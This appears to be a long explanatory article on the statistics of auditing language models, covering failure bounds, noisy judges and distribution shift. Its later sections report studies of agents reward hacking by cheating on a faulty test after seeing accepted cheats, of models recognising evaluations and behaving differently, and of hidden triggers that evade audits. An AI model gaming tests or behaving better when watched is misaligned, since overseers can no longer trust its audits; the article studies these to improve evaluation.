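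The same caution applies when an expert attacks a model by adapting each prompt to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A campaign can still be very informative. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at ε = 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and an auditor would need a reference model known to be unsafe to measure the success rate against unsafe models.

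### Failure rates of one in a billion

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem long before language models existed. Civil aviation regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for some equipment. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

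*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If an observer initially knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first see a billion hours without failure.

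A similar calculation works for prompts. If all failure rates are equally likely before testing, then after k clean prompts the next m are also all clean with probability (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). After 520 clean prompts, the chance is about 50% for the next 520 and 5% for the next 10,000. An auditor needs other evidence to justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered backup systems, formal proofs and past successes with the same development method, and found that even together these usually fell far short of the strictest requirements.

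A repair also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. They argue that because the repair may introduce a new fault, only another long period without failure can show that it did not.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

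Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because an auditor can run many copies in parallel and each query takes much less time than a flight. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that bounding the failure rate at one in a billion requires about 3 billion clean runs, or 35 days at 1,000 queries a second.

Someone then has to judge 3 billion answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself now matter more, including whether it detects failures correctly. If a judge overlooks half of a chatbot's failures at random, the true bound is twice the calculated one. More prompts will not reveal a kind of failure that the judge never recognises, such as a password spelled backwards.

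A proof can reduce the number of runs. Suppose an auditor can prove that a program never fails outside a small region of inputs, and that a fraction w of real inputs falls in this region. The auditor then needs to sample only inside it, where a failure rate of up to 10^(−9)/w is acceptable. This takes about 3w × 10^9 clean runs, which is 3 million if w is one in a thousand and 3,000 if w is one in a million.

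Ray and Thakkar built a tool that combines proof with sampling. In one example, a single step of automated reasoning proves the program correct on all inputs below 50, which make up 99.4% of use. The tool then samples only the larger inputs, so each run is about 175 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

The method needs the program's code and an exactly known input distribution, and it was tested on small programs that work with integers. For a chatbot, a comparable proof might cover the prompts that a simple filter answers with a fixed refusal before they reach the model.

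### Choosing inputs and receiving them

An auditor who works from logs doesn't choose the inputs. Goldreich and Ron (2015) prove in *On Sample-Based Testers* that testing a symmetric property, such as a limit on the failure rate, takes at most a constant factor more inputs with uniform random samples than with chosen queries. The exception is when the chosen queries would cover half the domain or more.

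Receiving inputs is much worse than choosing them if the rule compares related prompts. Suppose the tone of a prompt must make no difference to whether the chatbot reveals its password. The function f must then have the same value on any two prompts that differ only in tone. An auditor who can choose inputs picks a random prompt and tries it in two tones. If the chatbot is inconsistent on half of such pairs, the auditor has a 97% chance of finding an inconsistent pair by testing five, regardless of the number of input bits.

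Random samples are useless for this purpose until they include both versions of some prompt. Among k uniform samples from 2^n inputs, the expected number of such pairs is about k²/(2 × 2^n), so the auditor needs about √(2 × 2^n) samples to expect one. That is 90 samples for 12 bits, 1.5 million for 40 bits and 1.6 × 10^15 for 100 bits. Better analysis cannot help, because without a complete pair, a function with random but consistent values produces the same kind of answers as one whose values are all independent.

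For tests that compare more inputs at once, the number of random samples needed can be even closer to the N = 2^n queries of an exhaustive audit. Goldreich and Ron show how to replace a basic test of q queries, each uniformly distributed on its own, with a test that uses on the order of N^(1−1/q) random samples, which is √N for pairs. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* drops the condition that each query be uniformly distributed. It turns any test with a small, fixed number q of queries into one that uses N^(1−1/O(q² log² q)) random samples, often only slightly fewer than N.

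Some properties can be tested with far fewer samples than these general results suggest. On n-bit inputs, slightly more than n random samples usually determine a linear function. The auditor can then predict its value on further samples and look for a mismatch. Goldreich and Ron prove that testing linearity takes on the order of n + 1/ε random samples, compared with 1/ε chosen queries, where ε is the distance from linearity that the test must detect.

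They also describe an intermediate method in which the tester receives many inputs without answers and queries only some of them. An auditor with large logs could search them for pairs of prompts that differ only in tone and run the model only on those pairs.

### A guarantee for one distribution

The zero-failure bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in a set of prompts that is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A clean test then puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

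Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly by design, since the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate those of attackers and the queries came from ordinary users.

In property testing, a distribution-free tester must work for every input distribution, even when that distribution is unknown. It measures how far a function is from having the property under that same distribution. The test for "never breaks the rule" already meets this standard without extra queries.

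Other properties take many more queries to test when the input distribution is unknown. One example is monotonicity, which here means that adding a feature to a prompt never turns a failure into a compliant answer. About √n queries are enough to test it if the inputs are uniform, but a tester that must work for any input distribution needs exponentially many. The auditor cannot avoid this by first checking that the inputs are uniform, because that check also takes exponentially many samples.

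Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, propose a compromise called distribution-robust testing. It adds a third verdict, "abstain", to "accept" and "reject". With high probability, the tester must satisfy three conditions:

- If the function has the property, the tester does not reject it.
- If the function is far from having the property under the actual distribution, the tester does not accept it.
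- If the actual distribution is the assumed one, the tester does not abstain.

Most of their testers start from a simpler test that may wrongly reject a function when the distribution is not the assumed one, but rarely accepts a function that is far from having the property. The tester runs this test several times on the inputs it receives and several times on inputs it draws from the assumed distribution. If the two sets of runs accept about equally often, the tester reports the majority verdict, and otherwise it abstains.

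The next table compares the number of queries needed for two properties, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A conjunction is a function that equals 1 exactly when each of certain features is present or absent as specified. The chatbot that fails only on blunt French prompts with a forged authorisation is an example.

| Property and type of test | Uniform inputs assumed | Distribution-robust | Distribution-free |
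|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, chosen queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| Conjunction, random samples only | log n | log n | n |
| Monotonicity, queries fixed in advance | √n | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) | exponential in n |

For conjunctions, protecting against a wrong assumption takes almost no extra data. With random samples, for instance, the tester only has to rule out conjunctions of a few features, because a longer one is almost never 1 on uniform inputs. If the samples contradict this, the tester can abstain. For monotonicity, the protection takes many more queries, though still fewer than a distribution-free test.

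A distribution-robust tester relies on an assumption about the inputs, and abstains when a violation of that assumption would make its verdict unreliable. The auditor in the Deutsch–Jozsa problem relies on a promise instead, and has no such protection if the promise is false. But the tester's verdicts still apply only to the distribution that supplied the samples. If a chatbot's users start writing different prompts next month, no tester can detect that from this month's logs.

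## In what ways do real models break the promise?

Applied to a language model, the constant-or-balanced promise contains five assumptions: the failure rate is 0, 1/2 or 1, each prompt always gets the same answer, the judge is never wrong, every input counts equally, and a response either breaks the rule or does not. Evidence from real models contradicts all five, although some of the results on query counts still hold with different numbers.

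### Failure rates between zero and one half

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows an unwanted behaviour. They tested several Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Many prompts had a small but non-zero elicitation probability, often below 1%.

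A small test can therefore miss failures that a large deployment will produce, so Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from tests of only 100 to 1,000. Their Gumbel-tail method takes its name from a distribution that describes the largest of many random values. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
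2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the test prompts score at least as high as each.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithms of the fractions.
5. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as 1/90,000 for a deployment with 90,000 prompts, and convert the score back into a probability.

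Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a failure probability p of at least 10^(−6), and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts would fail about once in 460 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 powers of ten. 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated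 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

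In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
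| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

An automated judge labelled the responses from all 10,000 tries at each request. If it wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 on average, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo-3's responses must have been lower, because 82% of requests had no flagged responses. The table may overstate the risk for the other models.

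Angell and colleagues also found that importance sampling is a more efficient way to measure such small probabilities. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

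The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The method needs the model's weights, so a black-box auditor cannot use it.

At failure rates like these, the earlier query counts for rare failures apply. Certainty takes 2^n queries, the randomised audit takes about ln(1/δ)/ε, and a quantum search takes on the order of 1/√ε.

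### When extrapolation works

The forecasts suggest that these counts may be too pessimistic. The lower bounds allow for a model whose failures leave no trace in its other answers. In practice, prompts that fail once in a million tries may be a warning that others fail once in a hundred. Angell and colleagues found the same when they had another model reword the requests, then split the 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the test did not show that the method works for new topics.

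Extrapolation assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a smooth trend and that the test is large enough to reveal it. Similar prompts often don't have similar probabilities, and the method doesn't require them to. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a single rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in 8 million to 28%. Extrapolation can still work despite such jumps if the test contains enough of them to show how often they occur.

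Extrapolating from the highest scores in a test cannot forecast an isolated failure. If a chatbot reveals its password on one exact prompt and has no tendency to do so on any other, the ten highest scores in a test without that prompt contain no information about that failure.

The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. A model that behaves differently when it is being tested would also make the forecast misleading. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking one for billions of prompts would be too expensive.

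Where the assumptions hold, a forecast can reach much lower failure rates than the zero-failure bound, but it has no guaranteed error probability.

### Answers that change from run to run

If a model samples its words at random, f(x) becomes p(x), the probability of failure on prompt x, and the failure rate ε is the average of p(x) over all prompts. An auditor who draws a new random prompt for every query still sees a failure with probability ε each time, so the randomised audit needs the same number of queries as before.

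Even an exhaustive audit can't prove that the model always complies, because a prompt that gets a compliant answer once may get a non-compliant one the next time. No number of repeats can prove that p(x), the failure rate on prompt x, is zero. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a failure rate of exactly zero may be impossible.

An auditor who controlled the model's random numbers could treat them as extra input bits, which would make f a fixed function again. But an ordinary user cannot set these numbers, and 20 extra bits would make the exhaustive audit about a million times longer. The quantum circuit would also have to include the extra bits.

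Randomness also forces the auditor to choose between trying more prompts and repeating each one. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a formula for this choice. With k queries in total and m responses per prompt, the variance of an estimated average is

(m·B + W)/k,

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. For a failure rate, B is the variance of p(x) and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). Increasing m only increases the variance, so one response per prompt is best if new prompts cost nothing extra.

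Suppose a chatbot reveals its password half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, so ε = 1%. The table shows two ways to spend 1,000 queries.

| | 1,000 prompts, one response each | 100 prompts, ten responses each |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard error of the estimated rate** | 0.31 percentage points | 0.73 percentage points |
| **Chance of missing every failure** | 1 in 23,000 | 13% |

Results from real benchmarks support a similar approach. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its method therefore adds new questions first, then new wordings once the questions run out.

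Repeats are useful when the auditor cares about one particular prompt. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeats also help to show how precise a score is on a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. One run per task may give exactly the right average, but the evaluator cannot tell whether the other four runs would agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs, their method runs every task once and a random 220 a second time. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals on average than picking runs at random, and the median reduction was 31%.

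Greedy decoding, or setting the temperature to zero, removes most but not all of the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports asking a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

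The same query can get different answers because a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34%.

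An outside auditor usually cannot install such software. According to *GYROval* (2026), companies that offer models online do not guarantee identical answers at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. These studies compared wording, and the behaviour function changes less often than wording does, since 80 differently worded answers may all comply with the rule.

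The larger problem with greedy decoding is that an audit using it is informative about a deployed model only if the deployment is greedy too; otherwise, it tests a different system. A prompt that leaks 1% of the time when sampled will usually look safe under greedy decoding, because the most probable answer is a refusal.

### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction η of compliant responses (its false-alarm rate) and correctly flags a fraction s of the failures. As Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show, the auditor then observes a failure rate of

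η + (s − η)ε.

Even a model that never breaks the rule appears to fail at rate η. If η is 1%, an audit of 299 prompts that rejects at the first apparent failure will reject 95% of compliant models.

The auditor must determine whether the judge raises more alarms than its mistakes would explain. If the judge's false-alarm rate is η, a compliant model causes about ηk alarms in k queries, with a standard deviation of about √(ηk) when η is small. A model that fails on a fraction ε of queries adds about εk alarms if the judge misses few failures. The auditor can reliably detect this increase only if εk is several times larger than √(ηk), so k must be of order η/ε².

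Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers (η) and misses no bad ones, and the faulty model answers 0.01% of queries badly (ε). The auditor then needs about 11 million queries to keep the chances of failing a sound model and passing a faulty one at 5% each. That many queries produce around 110,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 330, and the faulty model adds about 1,090 more flags. With a perfect judge, 30,000 queries would be enough.

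This calculation assumes the auditor knows η exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate η by comparing the judge with human labels, and require stronger evidence to allow for the uncertainty. With 1,000 human-labelled compliant responses and η = 1%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.31 percentage points, about 31 times the excess the auditor wants to detect. More queries to the model do not reduce this error.

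Feng and colleagues also work out when their test is more likely to certify a good model than a test that uses only the human labels. When failures are rare and the judge misses none of them, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below roughly the model's failure rate. A judge with a false-alarm rate of η = 1% therefore doesn't help certify that a model fails about once in 10,000 responses.

The auditor can avoid most of these extra queries by having people check the alarms. In 30,000 responses, the judge would raise about 300 false alarms and three real ones, and a person could read all 303. This brings the number of queries back to about 3/(sε), but it doesn't catch the failures that the judge misses.

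Published error rates for judges vary widely, partly because the studies use different responses:

- *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a human on 185 responses. Their agreement on harmful compliance was 0.86 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses. These are shares of all 270 responses. Together with the other published figures, they imply that the judge flagged about 13% of the compliant responses and missed about 13% of the harmful ones.
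- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to attacks. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

For the last result, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This excluded the easy refusals, so the result does not mean that judges guess on ordinary responses. But an auditor who searches for rare failures selects responses in much the same way. Some attacks generate up to 10,000 responses per request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

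Under the original promise, an imperfect judge does little harm to the randomised audit. If the judge errs at random on 13% of responses, whether or not they break the rule, it flags 13% of a compliant model's responses and 50% of a balanced model's. An auditor can tell the two models apart with an error probability below 5% using 16 queries, instead of five with a perfect judge. The exhaustive audit and the single quantum query no longer give certainty about whether the model follows the rule. If the judge is a fixed program that always makes the same mistakes, both methods can still give certainty about what that program would flag.

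### Inputs that nobody sends

The Deutsch–Jozsa problem counts every input equally, but most strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that 10^100 of the 10^500 possible 100-token prompts are plausible. A chatbot that revealed its password on all the plausible prompts and no others would fail on only 10^(−400) of all prompts, so an auditor who drew token strings uniformly would almost certainly miss it. Conversely, a chatbot that failed on half of the gibberish and nothing else would be almost exactly balanced, although ordinary users would never see a failure.

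The uniform failure rate is therefore the wrong measure. Jones and colleagues instead define risk over the distribution of prompts the model will receive. The randomised audit's formula also applies here, as long as the auditor can draw prompts from that distribution.

The exhaustive count of 2^(n-1)+1 no longer applies, because what an auditor can rule out depends on how much of the distribution the queried prompts cover. If 1,000 stock questions make up 60% of a customer service chatbot's traffic, and it answers all of them correctly every time, its failure rate cannot exceed 40%, so 1,000 queries are enough to rule out a rate of one half. To prove that the chatbot never fails, the auditor would still have to try every prompt that anyone might send.

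The quantum circuit can also be adapted by starting with amplitudes equal to the square roots of the prompts' probabilities and reversing that preparation just before the measurement. The average sign is then 1 − 2ε, where ε is the weighted failure rate, so one query is again enough if the promise holds for that rate. But this would require building a quantum circuit that generates realistic prompts.

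An audit should also include some gibberish. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps swapping tokens to make the model more likely to comply. Such strings can look meaningless, and no ordinary user would type them. The auditor therefore needs at least two input distributions, one for users and one for attackers, and the second changes whenever someone invents a new attack.

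### Rules with degrees and disputes

Many rules do not divide responses neatly into compliant and non-compliant. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 (partial help with caveats) and above as harmful. They also counted a response as harmful if its instructions would not work but the model was clearly trying to help. Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 and above as harmful.

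The choice of threshold can change the verdict. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss its password in English but always mentions in French that the password is a city's name. The chatbot is constant if only the full password counts as a leak, but balanced if any hint counts.

An auditor who keeps the graded scores does not have to choose a threshold before the test. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that about 18,400 random queries are enough to estimate the failure rate at every threshold at once to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. A single threshold requires the same number. The auditor can then report how the failure rate depends on the strictness of the rule.

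Disagreement about what the rule means is harder to handle. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the same responses. Their labels were closer on topics such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, labelled most responses in those fields unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. Collecting more labels from the same judges would not remove this difference, because it reflects a different view of the rule. When the six models judged the requests for advice and for automated decisions, the share they called safe ranged from 13% to 81%.

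People also disagree about whether a response is harmful. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, but even after they settled their differences, only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automated judges had disagreed, so the share of unclear cases would be lower in ordinary use.

Once the auditor fixes a judge and a threshold, f has only two values again and the query counts apply to it. The result then applies only to that judge's interpretation of the rule. If another reasonable judge would label 5% of the responses differently, the failure rates under the two judges can differ by up to five percentage points, however many prompts the auditor tries.

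## What if the model behaves differently in tests than in use?

Every query count so far depends on the assumption that one fixed function answers both the auditor and the users. Even an exhaustive audit depends on it. An auditor who has tried all 4,096 prompts on a chatbot has a proof about the function that answered those queries, but the proof doesn't cover the users' prompts if a different function answers them.

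The assumption can fail in three ways:

- The inputs that trigger a failure are rare in the test and common in use. The function may be the same, but the auditor and the users see different parts of it.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.
- The operator changes the model after the audit.

### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Suppose an auditor tests the chatbot that reveals its password in French, using prompts of which only one in 100,000 is in French. The chatbot then goes into service in Montreal, where half the prompts are in French. With 10,000 test prompts, the auditor has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If none fail, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which is correct for the test prompts, but the failure rate in Montreal is 50%.

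Srivastava gives the similar example of a self-driving car that developers test with almost no snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. He proves a lower bound on the auditor's error in such cases by comparing a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on certain trigger inputs. These inputs make up a share ε of the evaluation distribution and a larger share p of the deployment distribution. The loss gap L is the extra harm the unsafe model causes on a trigger input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the unsafe model fails on every trigger input and nowhere else, L is 1 and ε is its failure rate in the test.

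The auditor draws k prompts from the evaluation distribution and estimates the average harm in use. All k prompts miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^k. Both models then give the same answers, so the auditor has to report the same estimate for both. The true values differ by p·L, so the estimate is wrong by at least half of that for one of the two models. From this, Srivastava derives that the auditor's expected error on the worse of the two models is at least

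(1/4)·p·L·(1 − ε)^k.

For the chatbot in Montreal, ε is 0.00001, k is 10,000, p is 1/2 and L is 1. The factor (1 − ε)^k is then 0.905, and the bound is 0.113, or 11.3 percentage points.

The true minimum is about twice as large, because the proof first reduces the estimate to a guess about which model the auditor has, which loses a factor of two. Let q = (1 − ε)^k. The auditor's best strategy is to report p·L·q/(1 + q) after a clean test and p·L after a failure, which gives an expected error of p·L·q/(1 + q) for either model.

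| Test prompts | Chance of missing every French prompt | Srivastava's lower bound | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 12.4 points | 24.9 points |
| 10,000 | 90% | 11.3 points | 23.8 points |
| 100,000 | 37% | 4.6 points | 13.4 points |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |

This chatbot is balanced under the deployment distribution, so the original promise holds there. Five prompts drawn from real use would have a 97% chance of exposing the fault, while the auditor needs about 300,000 test prompts to do nearly as well.

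An auditor who can choose the inputs can try French. To defeat such an auditor, Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs at random, so that choosing the queries doesn't find them any faster. But the triggers are then on average as rare in use as in the test, and the lower bound falls to (1/4)·ε·L·(1 − kε). With the same numbers, that is about 0.0002 percentage points, 50,000 times less than before. Srivastava concludes that a large gap between test and use requires an additional, unproven assumption from cryptography. If it holds, a model can fail constantly in use even though no auditor with feasible computing power can find a failure from inputs and outputs alone.

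Srivastava points out that these worst-case results do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has one.

### Agents that see other agents cheat

A set of 17 preregistered experiments found a strong trigger in unmodified models (Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). The experiments used 20,111 AI agents from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

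Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In an audit, the record is part of the input x. An auditor who tests agents one at a time, with no record, never samples the inputs that trigger the failure. The trigger's share ε of the test inputs is then zero, so the chance of missing it, (1 − ε)^k, stays at 1 for any number of queries k. An auditor who includes an accepted cheat in the record has a 94% chance of seeing a failure on the first query.

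Thinking of it is the hard part, because small details of the context had large effects:

- With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents in teams whose instructions lacked that sentence, 4 of 68 did.
- A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.
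- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The last result means that an auditor who starts a fresh conversation for every query may miss behaviour that depends on what came before. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared.

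The models also differed in how an accepted cheat affected them. With one in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of runs instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in the record. If those runs were independent, its cheating rate in this setting is below 3.5% with 95% confidence. The ranking may not carry over to other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

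The experiments measure the loss gap L, which is about 0.9 for the agents in the 94% result. They don't measure p, the trigger's share of real use, and it is still unknown how often agents at work see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

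### Models that recognise a test

If the model recognizes a test from something in the prompt, this is a special case of a trigger. The model behaves worse on inputs that look like real use, which are rare in the test and common afterwards.

Language models carry the information needed to tell tests from use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. For every model, at the best layer, a randomly chosen test prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

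The most recent developer figures are for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal state represented the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognizing the test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

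A black-box auditor would have missed most of this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model clearly recognised a test in 7.6% of conversation turns but mentioned it in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

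Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which it describes as very tentative, that added one line telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. An auditor needs about 45 runs with the line and 45 without it to detect the first difference reliably, and about 3,300 of each to detect the second.

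Comparing a model's behaviour when it is told about a test with its behaviour when it is not told measures the effect of telling it. If the model already classifies both conditions as likely tests, the comparison would show no difference, even if that classification strongly affects its behaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. As agents, all six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap was also largest in the models that most often guessed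 the purpose wrongly. A failed test may therefore reflect a misunderstanding that would not arise in use.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work in which changing a model's awareness of a test moved its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. In openly available reasoning models, adding or deleting remarks about being tested changed their answers little or not at all. Even so, an outside evaluator mentioned in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

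If a model recognises a random share r of the test prompts as tests, always complies on those, and fails on the rest at the same rate ε as in use, its failure rate in the test is (1 − r)·ε. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the zero-failure bound by 1 − r. For 520 prompts with no failures, this raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.0% if r is 43%, and to 57% if r is 99%. If the model recognises every test prompt, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

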